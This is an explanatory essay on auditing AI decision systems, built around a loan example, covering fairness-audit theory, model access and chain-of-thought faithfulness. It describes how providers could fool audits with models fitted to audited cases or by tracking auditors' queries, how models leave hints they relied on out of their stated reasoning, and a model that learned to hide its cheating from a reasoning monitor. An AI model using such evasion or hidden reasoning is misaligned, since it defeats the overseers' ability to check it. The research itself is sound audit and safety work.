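An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if every model in this set has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate. The width of the set is its largest gap minus its smallest, so a manipulation-proof audit needs a width of at most 2ε. In the cutoff example, eight answers leave only one possible set of decisions, so the width is 0.

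Certifying a gap in this way can take far more queries than estimating it. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, the family contains every pattern of answers for one group. A fixed number of random queries is enough to estimate the gap to within 25 points with 90% probability, however large the group is, but the number needed to certify it to the same precision grows in proportion to the group's size.

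Their main bounds, ignoring constant factors, are:

| Method | What it achieves | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Estimates the current model's gap | 1/ε² |
| Random sampling | Certifies the gap for every consistent model | At most (1/ε²) × ln(number of models in the family) |
| Best deterministic strategy | Certifies the gap | Cost(H), which never exceeds the row above |
| Binary searches on a linear model | Estimates the gap | About the number of inputs, times a logarithmic factor |

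The logarithm in the second row increases with flexibility, from about 5 for the 201 possible cutoffs to about 139 for all 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns of decisions.

Yan and Zhang define Cost step by step. For any set V of models that are still consistent,

Cost(V) = 0 if the width of V is at most 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of (max over y of Cost(V after the answer y to x)) otherwise

The auditor asks the question x that leaves the fewest further queries after its worst possible answer y. For a cutoff, this is binary search. No deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer queries, but even approximating Cost is computationally intractable for large families.

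Yan and Zhang therefore designed a practical algorithm that may need more queries, but only by logarithmic factors. They tried it on logistic regression models for COMPAS and a dataset of student grades. With budgets of 20 to 120 queries, it always left a narrower consistent set than random sampling. Logistic regression draws a straight boundary between approvals and refusals, so well-chosen queries can reveal a lot about it.

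### Why clever questions stop helping

They reveal nothing extra about a sufficiently flexible model. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that when a family can fit any pattern of answers, no audit strategy can beat random sampling. For the lender, their formula is

width = 2 − (share of men checked + share of women checked)

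The proof relies on the fact that if every pattern of decisions is possible, the decision on one applicant rules out nothing about anyone else. The width therefore depends only on how many people are checked in each group, and an auditor can check the same numbers by picking people at random within each group.

The width does not depend on the answers. If the lender had approved all 20 of the men checked and refused all 20 of the women checked, the possible gap would run from −0.6 to 1.0, still a width of 1.6. To reduce the width to 0.1, the auditor would have to check 95% of each group.

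The theorem also applies when the auditor does not know the model's form, because the auditor must then treat every pattern as possible. A lender that uses a simple cutoff but keeps the form of its rule secret can therefore be as hard to certify as one that uses a huge neural network.

But a width of 1.6 covers all possible results, however unlikely. The models at the ends of the range approve every unchecked applicant of one sex, including people who are almost certain to default, so a lender that wants to be repaid has little reason to use them.

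Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can fit any moderate number of audited cases and still predict accurately elsewhere, which researchers call benign overfitting. A company could train such a model to give the answers the auditor expects on the audited cases and serve the company's own objective on the rest, so it would not have to lie. This worry is more realistic, but the formal extension still relies on models that sort the remaining applicants by sex rather than by how likely they are to repay.

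Many models are more flexible than a single cutoff but still have limits. Suppose the lender approves only people on a list of at most 50 names. The auditor has found 24 of those names among the 40 people checked, so at most 26 remain. The gap can therefore be at most 26 points in either direction, which gives a width of 0.52. If the list can hold 104 names or more, the width is again 1.6. Godinot and colleagues use lists like this to show how the auditor's uncertainty grows with a model's memory.

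### Flexibility matters more than learning

A rule is harder to audit through queries when its form is flexible or unknown, whether a person wrote it or training produced it. For example, a written list of names is harder to audit this way than a cutoff because the list can treat any applicant differently from everyone with similar finances.

A small learned model can be fairly easy to audit. Suppose the lender's model is linear and has five inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and approves the loan if the total is high enough. An auditor with live access can invent an applicant, hold four of the inputs fixed and vary the fifth until the decision flips. Halving the range ten times locates that point to within about a thousandth of the range, so repeating the search for all five inputs takes about 50 queries. If each input can flip the decision, the five points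 determine the whole boundary between approval and refusal. Yan and Zhang's method for linear models works roughly this way. They proved that it is efficient for groups whose characteristics follow normal distributions.

By contrast, a loan program that hundreds of employees have written over thirty years, with thousands of exceptions and settings, might take far more than 50 queries to map. The auditor could read the code instead, but might not be able to work out how all the exceptions interact. A short formula learned in training would be more useful.

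Godinot and colleagues tested how flexibility relates to auditing in linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. They tried 500 settings in all and, for each, measured capacity as the model's ability to fit random labels. They then simulated random audits of 10% of the records and calculated the width of the consistent set.

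| Dataset | Records | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Student grades | 395 | Even simple models could fit much of the data, which made some of them hard to audit |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Linear models and perceptrons had very small widths, and no model had much capacity |
| Adult census income | 22,268 | Linear models and perceptrons had very small widths, while some tree-based models came close to the maximum |

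Width increased with capacity on all three datasets, but at least on the two larger ones, the settings that predicted best on new data mostly had low capacity and a width near zero. That fits poorly with the paper's broader claim that the large-capacity models common in practice are particularly hard to audit. On this evidence, a company that simply picked the most accurate tree or linear model would usually be easy to audit.

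A company could evade the audit with little loss of accuracy. Godinot and colleagues compared the most accurate settings with those hardest to audit, and accuracy differed by less than 1% in ten of the twelve combinations of model type and dataset. These figures may not apply to large neural networks, which they did not test.

### How far a lender can move after an audit

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much bias a fully flexible company can always add after an audit. Suppose the lender approves 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women, so the gap is zero. To favour men as much as possible, it would approve the 40 men it had refused and refuse the 60 women it had approved. Each of these 100 changes would widen the gap by one percentage point.

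An auditor with 40 checks can block at most 40 of those changes, because the lender must keep its answers for anyone the auditor checked. At least 60 points therefore remain available. In general,

increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) / size of the larger group

where N is the number of decisions the company would like to change and B is the number of checks.

Choosing cases carefully helps the auditor in one direction only. The random check of 20 men and 20 women left room for a gap of 80 points either way. If the auditor instead uses all 40 checks on the refused men, the lender can add at most 60 points in favour of men, but it can refuse every man and approve every woman, which is a gap of 100 points in favour of women. The total range is still 160 points, or a width of 1.6, as the 2024 theorem requires.

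A sample of only refused men would also be useless for estimating the lender's true gap. Verma and colleagues therefore consider audits whose sample must reflect that gap to within a tolerance. With equal numbers of men and women in the sample and a tolerance of five points, their formula raises the minimum from 60 points to 79.

Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regression or neural network a company could use without changing the audited answers. The increase in the gap was consistently smaller than the theoretical bound. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the increase was very small once the auditor had checked more than about 50 cases. On the student data, checking cases close to the model's decision boundary worked better than checking random ones, especially for neural networks. This is consistent with the random-sampling theorem because these models could not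 fit every possible pattern.

Another defence is to hide the sample from the company. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public advertising library, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam advertisements than they would have with other search terms.

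A lender could cheat in a similar way by falsifying its answers during an audit. If an audit covers 200 men and 200 women, two false answers are enough to hide one percentage point of bias. Godinot, Azogagh and their co-authors propose that the lender first commit to answers for a much larger set of cases. The auditor then reads a random subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides the auditor's selection from the lender. The subset includes a few cases whose true answers the auditor already knows, so a false answer to one of them exposes the lender.

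In their calculations, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching a company that was hiding half of its bias. The figure comes from formulas, not from observed attempts to cheat. It assumes that the company falsifies enough answers to have an 80% chance of passing. The formula gives a sufficient number of false answers, so a company might get away with fewer. Secrecy should also help against a later switch of models, since the company would have to keep its answers the same across the whole larger set.

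### Auditing a model that changes

Companies also change their models for legitimate reasons. The trained lender might move from version 3.2 to 3.3 because interest rates have risen and the old model has become less accurate. Companies don't always give notice of such changes. Godinot and colleagues mention in their 2026 paper that Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation.

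Manipulation-proof auditing works poorly when the model is updated. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) points out that Yan and Zhang's approach takes about as many queries as reconstructing the model. A company that must keep all of those answers the same can hardly change its model.

Ajarra and Basu propose a different arrangement. The company tells the auditor which family of models it wants to adopt, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The auditor estimates the old model's gap from a sample of its decisions, then looks for models in the new family that would have the same gap. They call these models the prospect class. A weak audit requires the auditor to find one such model, while a strong audit requires finding all of them so that the company can choose.

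The sample size depends on how flexible the new family is. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which a family can give every possible pattern of answers. Models that separate points on a plane with a straight line can do this for three points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3.

An auditor measuring only the gap between groups can ignore some differences between patterns. For three points, two from one group and one from the other, Ajarra and Basu reduce the eight patterns to five. They call the resulting measure the SP dimension, after statistical parity, another name for demographic parity. It is never larger than the VC dimension. The sample needed for a weak audit grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε². Families with infinite VC dimension are still not auditable in either sense.

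Ajarra and Basu tested the method by replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled decisions, the error in the estimated gap was about 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 on the student data. They examined a finite sample of models from each new family because searching the whole family was intractable. An error of 2.3 points would concern a lender whose rule allows a gap of only five points.

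An update that preserves the gap can still change how the lender treats individuals. A new model could approve 60% of men and 60% of women, as before, but choose different people. It could refuse everyone in district 14 and still belong to the prospect class. An auditor would have to test the update separately against each of the lender's other constraints.

A later paper, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), studies how to measure the gap without learning the rest of the model. The auditor asks for comparisons between members of different groups and learns only how the model treats the groups relative to each other. The number of queries depends partly on how many of these comparisons the model family can change without affecting the others, and more such comparisons require more queries. This answers a question that Yan and Zhang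 had left open.

In the experiments, the auditor could estimate the gap accurately even though several different models were consistent with the answers. This helps a lender protect its trade secrets, but it doesn't help an applicant find out what the model will decide in her case.

### What a continuous log adds

These methods test a model on a limited number of cases, while a continuous audit module reads every decision the lender makes. For last year's applicants, the share checked is 100% in both groups, so the width is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If the log is complete and records each applicant's group, the auditor knows last year's approval gap exactly, no matter how flexible the model is.

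Continuous logging also makes it harder to pass an audit with one model and serve customers with another, because the second model's decisions enter the log too. If approval rates suddenly moved to an extreme such as 92% for men and 12% for women, a few dozen applications would probably be enough to show it. The worst-case ranges therefore exaggerate what a lender under continuous audit could do undetected for long. A shift of two percentage points could still go unnoticed for thousands of decisions, and the module detects any change, large or small, only after the lender has refused some people. Verma and colleagues leave monitoring during deployment to future work, so their bounds do not show how much it would limit manipulation.

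The log does not determine how a trained model will treat new applicants. For the lender with an income cutoff, a year of decisions might show that the highest refused income was $2,990 and the lowest approved income was $3,000. As long as the rule stays the same, the auditor can predict almost every future decision. But if the lender used a trained model that could have any form, the same log would be consistent with any decision on the next new case.

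In practice, an auditor would assume that the model treats similar applicants similarly. This is probably reasonable for ordinary applicants, since the log contains many people like them and the auditor can check how consistent the model has been. The assumption is much weaker for unusual applicants. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include very little snow, but which is then used by someone in a snowy region who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

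If a condition appears in a share ε of cases, the number of independent cases needed to see it at least once, with a probability of failure of at most η, is about

ln(1/η) / ε

Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 is a seasonal farm worker. The log must contain about 3,000 applications to have a 95% chance of including even one, and one decision is very weak evidence of how the model treats such workers in general. If the lender starts advertising to farm workers, it will receive many applications of a kind that is rare in its log. The auditor could ask for live access to the model and test it on invented applications from farm workers before the campaign begins.

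The lender could also make its model more predictable by limiting its form. For example, it might promise that a higher income will never turn an approval into a refusal if everything else stays the same. If the model refused an applicant with an income of $2,850, the auditor would then know that the same model would also refuse an otherwise identical applicant with $2,500. A log could reveal a violation of this rule, but the auditor would have to analyze the model itself to confirm that the rule always holds.

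## Do a model's internals or stated reasons reveal its rules?

Besides studying a model's decisions, an auditor can look for learned rules in its parameters and internal computations, which companies are reluctant to show to outsiders. The auditor can also look in the log's "reason" field, which the lender's program fills in for every refusal.

### The dispute over access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor needs more than a model's inputs and outputs. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor tests those that seem relevant and may miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. Queries, like logs, can prove that a failure exists, but proving that there is none requires further assumptions. Queries also test the system only as a whole. If the lender had added a filter that overturns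 some of the model's refusals, an auditor who saw balanced approval rates could not tell whether the model or the filter had balanced them. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

With white-box access, an auditor can also compute gradients, which show how to change an input to move the output fastest, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can train the model a little further to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back, or look for concepts the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. At the lender, an auditor with this access might find that most of the 200,000 past loans came from branches with few female customers.

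Companies object that auditors might leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run programs on a model through an interface that never releases the parameters, or work in a secure room at the company under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, arrive at black-box access by elimination. They consider giving the auditor the training data, the training procedure or the model's architecture without its parameters. None of these shows what the deployed model does, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. Only the trained model can show that, and querying it is the least intrusive way to examine it. Cen and Alur therefore call black-box access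 the necessary minimum, and they think it has advantages of its own:

- It exposes few trade secrets and little private data.
- The auditor can test situations that have not arisen yet, including before the model goes into use.
- The same test works on any model with the same kinds of input and output, so the lender's auditor could reuse it when version 3.3 replaces version 3.2.
- Repeating a query is cheap. To audit a human hiring department this way, the auditor would have to gather everyone involved and ask them to judge a stack of applications, and they could hide their real preferences.

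The claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice goes too far, because it holds only if the company gives the auditor the same model it gives its customers. Some language models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions and may not explain an individual decision. They would decide how much more access to grant by treating the audit as a statistical test. If the law presumes that the lender's approval gap is within five points until an auditor proves otherwise, the lender gains by disclosing as little as possible. If the lender must instead disprove a presumed violation, it has a reason to give auditors access to its model.

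### What more access buys

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later tested the question experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how much of the audited model the networks could see, how many queries or transcripts the networks got, and how many parameters the networks had, as a proxy for computing power.

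A neural network passes an input through a series of hidden layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The last layer turns these into a raw score, which becomes a decision. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the decision (or, for a language model, the reply). The next level added the score, and each level after that added one more hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output.

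The two detection tasks used AUROC, the probability that the auditor rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | Gain from more access | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the approval gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 1 to 3 percentage points | Error falls by 4 to 10 points if the auditor's network is large enough |
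| Detect an answer that belongs to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Little beyond 100 queries per model |
| Detect a lie | Four language models | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first hidden layer seen, then by 0.01 or less per layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, and by 0.06 with them |

Access did little for the fairness task because an approval gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, and the difficulty is collecting enough of them. A larger auditing network also helped more than access did, cutting the error by 2 to 10 points.

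In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer returned the model's answer to a similar case, chosen because it got the opposite decision. An auditor who saw only "approved" or "refused" did no better than chance, however many queries it made. The raw score and the hidden layers helped because they contained information about the substituted case. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, presumably because it preserves details that later layers discard. This assumes the developer passes on the substituted case's real activations. Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers consistently would be harder than flipping one answer. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

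To study lies, the researchers used replies from models instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive. The auditor reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. On average, more transcripts did not fully make up for the lack of access to a hidden layer, though they could for one of the four models. Using a network with 25 times as many parameters raised the AUROC by at most 0.035.

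These results partly support both sides of the dispute. An auditor who wants to measure the lender's monthly approval gap should ask for more decisions before asking for activations, but seeing inside the model helps more when the auditor suspects that the lender is returning false answers. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs and artificial data, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to a real lender.

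### An audit by queries alone

A large language model can make much better use of queries than these small networks. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit models that predict how stroke patients will fare after six months. They trained eight models on records from a large clinical trial, then made 24 copies with one flaw planted in each. They did not tell Astra which models had flaws. Astra could send a model data on invented patients and do calculations on the predictions, but could see nothing else. It audited each of the 32 models three times, typically in about 16 minutes.

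The planted flaws were of three kinds, and Astra found 69 of 72:

| Planted flaw | Example | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk set too low for a subgroup | Patients over 75 with a certain symptom | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | A symptom that should raise the predicted risk lowers it | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | Risk jumps at an arbitrary blood pressure | 24 of 24 |

All three misses were on one model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder on the risk of death. This was the weakest of the reversed effects. Since the three runs on each model always agreed, the result amounts to detecting 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. The flaws were also large enough that, in the subgroups, which held 6% to 13% of patients, they would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.

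Astra also raised many false alarms. It reported 1,132 problems, and 60% of the 1,089 that a program could check failed the check. Most of these failures described something real but small, usually a minor step in a model built from decision trees, which normally predict in steps. But 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, and it averaged more problems per run on these models (17.3) than on the flawed ones (10.0).

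Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs in which it found one. That would help an auditor who already knew that the model had a serious flaw. On the clean models, the first item passed the check in only 6 runs, and in 11 the program could not find that item. Liu and Yang sensibly suggest that a program should test each reported problem on the model before a person reads it.

The researchers' purpose-built script found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed. The comparison is uneven because the researchers knew which flaws to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors. But Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of problem, so the study does not show what Astra would find without being told what to look for.

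In a small white-box comparison, Liu and Yang gave Astra the parameters of the two neural networks without planted flaws and asked it, as in every run, to write a formula that imitates the model. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 94.7% with queries alone. The parameters therefore added little to the description of these two networks. Because neither network had planted flaws, the comparison did not test whether access to parameters helps find them.

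Their companion study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), tested the question on simulated patients. When Astra read the weights without tools, it did well on networks with 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. With a calculator, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, even when the network had 38,401 weights, and queries worked as well as access to the weights. It also found the affected subgroup in a network trained on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65. A loan model could have the same fault if the lender's records of past defaults were less complete for some groups.

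For a model about the size of the trained lender, this is good evidence for Cen and Alur's position. Queries worked because the models were regular enough for a formula to approximate them. The random-sampling theorem shows that if a model could fit any pattern of answers, well-chosen queries would do no better than random ones. The studies also don't resolve Casper and colleagues' concern about rare failures. A flaw that affects a tenth of patients is much easier to find by querying than one that appears only with a particular combination of 25 inputs.

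### Finding a feature and finding the rule

An auditor with white-box access usually interprets a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about a case from them. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the trained lending model's activations encode ethnicity, which is not among its inputs. The auditor runs the model on 5,000 applications from people whose ethnicity is known and saves the activations at each layer. The auditor then trains a probe to predict ethnicity from the activations for most of these cases and tests it on the rest. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses this method at every layer of a language model, compressing the activations to 50 numbers and fitting a logistic regression to them.

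If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about ethnicity, but the model may not use it. Postal district is correlated with ethnicity, so a probe might succeed on any network that passes the district along, even if the district doesn't affect the score. A failed probe can be more informative. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than a few replies without it. A simple probe might still miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

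The auditor has to change a feature to find out whether the model uses it. In activation patching, the auditor runs the model on an applicant from district 14, replaces some of the activations with those from an otherwise identical applicant from district 3, and sees whether the refusal becomes an approval. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several difficulties with such interventions. Changing one set of activations can alter things the auditor did not mean to touch. A model may also have several routes to the same answer, so that blocking one has no effect. The more precise methods require a lot of computation on large models, while methods that require less, such as probes, find only correlations.

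If the patch works and the refusal becomes an approval, the auditor has learned that the district matters for this applicant. The rule might still be to refuse everyone from district 14, or only those with debts above $5,000, or only those whose income falls short by less than $200. To choose between these rules, the auditor has to repeat the test on many applicants, which is much the same work as querying the model from outside.

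A probe can also learn the wrong feature. Goyal and colleagues tested their lie detectors on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, such as falsely denying knowledge of an answer. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance. All the lies in training followed an instruction to lie, so the detectors may have learned to recognise the effects of that instruction. More training data generally made the hidden-layer detectors slightly worse on the new lies.

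Some interpretability work does recover a procedure. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The model combined something like a memorised table for sums of "about 36 and about 60" with a separate calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

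### Does the reason field name the real reason?

A language model that makes loan decisions can write out its reasoning before each decision, and the lender can save this text in the log. Researchers call the text chain-of-thought, and many treat it as a record of how the model decided. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought. It classified 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as relying on the text as an account of what the model computes.

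Researchers usually test this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one test, they reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on new questions, and across all the tests accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

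The problem persisted in newer models trained to reason at length. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested such models with six kinds of hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* on 12 models with downloadable parameters. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

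It would be a mistake to conclude that models became much more candid between the two studies, because the result depends heavily on who judges the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three methods judged the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The table shows how often each found an acknowledgement:

| Method | All 12 models | Hints that a person favours an answer | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-27B |
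|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for key phrases | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% | 97.5% |
| Key phrases, then a panel of three language models | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% | 68.3% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third. The rankings differ because mentioning a hint is different from admitting to relying on it. A model can write "the professor suggested C", then give an apparently independent derivation of C. Borderline cases also need a rule. For example, the judge in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) must count "it seems to be the expected answer" as an acknowledgement, although the phrase names no source.

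If the lender's log keeps only the final answer, it loses most of the acknowledgements. In Young's data, a search for key phrases found them in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the admission, though a short answer may simply leave most things out.

Some researchers think these tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, because it might omit one influence and still contain steps the answer depended on. Researchers can test the steps directly by deleting or corrupting them and checking whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12", so the answer probably didn't depend on that line.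 A changed answer is weaker evidence that the model relied on the deleted or corrupted step, because the edit may have disrupted the model in some other way.

### Hidden reasons in loan decisions

A lender's auditor will care less about artificial hints than about influences that nobody planted. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such influences in seven language models that decided on loans, job applications and university admissions. A separate language model read some of the applications and proposed features that might affect the decision. For each feature, the system wrote two versions of an application that differed only in that feature, and the tested model decided both. A feature counted as an unstated influence if approvals differed significantly between the versions and the model's reasoning cited the feature in no more than 30% of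 the cases where the decision flipped.

Adding one sentence about religion to 2,500 synthetic loan applications changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and said that good credit outweighed it in the other.

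Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Two approved formally written applications more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. A language model produced the paired versions, so some of these differences could be side effects of the rewriting, although a quality check had removed 42% of the proposed features. To test the method, the team secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain features and hide that it was doing so. The method detected 85% of these planted biases.

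An auditor who checked the reason field row by row would pass both religion decisions, because the stated debt ratio was correct and lenders normally consider it. The influence of religion shows up only when the two decisions are compared, which requires live access to the model.

### Using stated reasons anyway

Training can make models mention the influences on their answers more often. In examples from *CRoS* (2026), a model trained with a reward for reasoning that affects its answers mentions the hint, while a model trained by an older method follows it without saying so. The new model still gives the hinted wrong answer, so the training improved the record but not the decision. Training can also make the record worse. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model lost reward when a monitor flagged its reasoning, and it learned to write harmless-looking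 reasoning while continuing to cheat. If the lender wants its reason field to stay informative, it should avoid rewarding the model for giving reasons that the audit module accepts.

Barez and colleagues would keep using such text for communication and monitoring, as long as nobody takes it as sufficient evidence of how a model decided. An incriminating reason is stronger evidence than an innocent one. If the field reads "lives in district 14, where people don't repay", the lender should investigate at once, whereas a fair model and a biased one would both write "income too low". Even an incriminating mention needs checking. In Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' demographics, but in the loan task it described them as irrelevant to the decision.

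A model's written reasoning is probably most reliable when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. A simple loan decision may not be that hard. An audit module can still compare the stated facts with the other fields in the log, and flag a refusal that cites an income of $2,580 when the application lists $2,850. It can also collect the most common reasons for the auditor to test.

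An auditor with live access can also test a stated reason by changing the input it cites. If the applicant at 10:42:07 was refused because of a low income, the same application should succeed with $6,000 a month in place of $2,850. If the model still refuses it, "income too low" was at best part of the reason, and the applicant could have spent years trying to earn more for nothing.

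## Can an AI model judge what written rules cannot express?

Suppose the lender starts logging the full text of its refusal letters, and one of them reads: "Next time, you might ask for an amount that suits someone in your position." Many applicants would find this insulting, but the letter passes every rule in the audit module because it contains no banned word and gives a true reason for the refusal.

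A list of conditions can't capture respect, because the same words can be kind or contemptuous depending on who receives them and why. Honesty also depends on context, since a lender can truthfully say "Many people in your district get loans from us" and still mislead an applicant it will never approve. Whether closing an account over a late payment is proportionate depends on the sum, the customer's history and what else the lender could have done.

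People can judge such cases, but a large lender sends more letters than its staff could reread. Researchers who evaluate AI agents have the same problem and now commonly use a language model as a judge.

### How a model judges a log

The judge receives an excerpt from the log and a written standard, and returns a verdict with reasons. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) includes the full prompt used. The judge must assess separately whether the agent stayed within what the user had authorised and whether its actions were safe in themselves. It must identify the strongest evidence for and against a risk, cite the relevant steps, and give a score from 1 (clearly safe) to 5 (severe harm). Wang and Gao count a score of 3 or more as a violation. The prompt also labels background material as evidence, not instructions, presumably because outsiders may have written some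 of it.

The lender could give an AI judge each letter, the application and a standard such as "a refusal must not belittle the applicant". Human reviewers would read a sample, which must include letters that the judge passed, because otherwise they cannot find the violations it missed.

An AI judge is a poor substitute for rules that can be written down. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, tested both on customer service procedures. A second language model that checked each action and a set of compiled rules each stopped the agent on 98% of forbidden tasks, but agents completed only 24% of permitted tasks under the model, compared with 90% under the rules. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) sensibly uses ordinary code to check facts, such as what a tool did, and a judge to handle violations that depend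 on the meaning of a request or an action.

### Results on recorded behaviour

*R-Judge* (2024) is a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Written rules do surprisingly well on it. Xiao and colleagues derived rules from its list of risks and caught 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records they flagged were in fact unsafe. They describe the missed records as "semantic rather than procedural", and an AI judge should help with these.

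*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives AI judges a memory of earlier cases labeled by humans. For each new record, the software finds the three most similar cases and adds them to the prompt, along with an explanation of each label. This raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on *R-Judge* from 81.2% to 96.1%, about the same as a single human annotator (95.7%). Three random cases raised it only to 82.8%, so most of the gain came from the relevance of the cases. However, the cases came from the same collection as the test records, and a lender starting out would have no such collection.

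More recent results vary a lot between collections. Wang and Gao compared five judges on 5,219 records. The two with the best overall scores were JEV, which chooses from fixed answers without explaining them, and GLM-5.2, a general language model. False alarm rates here follow from the counts they published:

| Collection | JEV: violations caught | JEV: false alarms | GLM-5.2: violations caught | GLM-5.2: false alarms |
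|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 84.7% | 7.5% | 88.2% | 0.8% |
| ATBench | 99.2% | 12.1% | 77.3% | 2.1% |
| TraceSafe | 63.8% | 25.1% | 59.6% | 4.2% |
| MCPHunt | 69.1% | 16.6% | 31.2% | 2.1% |

MCPHunt tests whether agents carry data such as passwords across boundaries between services. GLM-5.2 caught nearly nine in ten unsafe records in R-Judge but fewer than a third in MCPHunt. These figures leave out records for which a judge returned no valid verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right in 98.7% of its valid verdicts on ATBench but returned none for 94% of the unsafe records.

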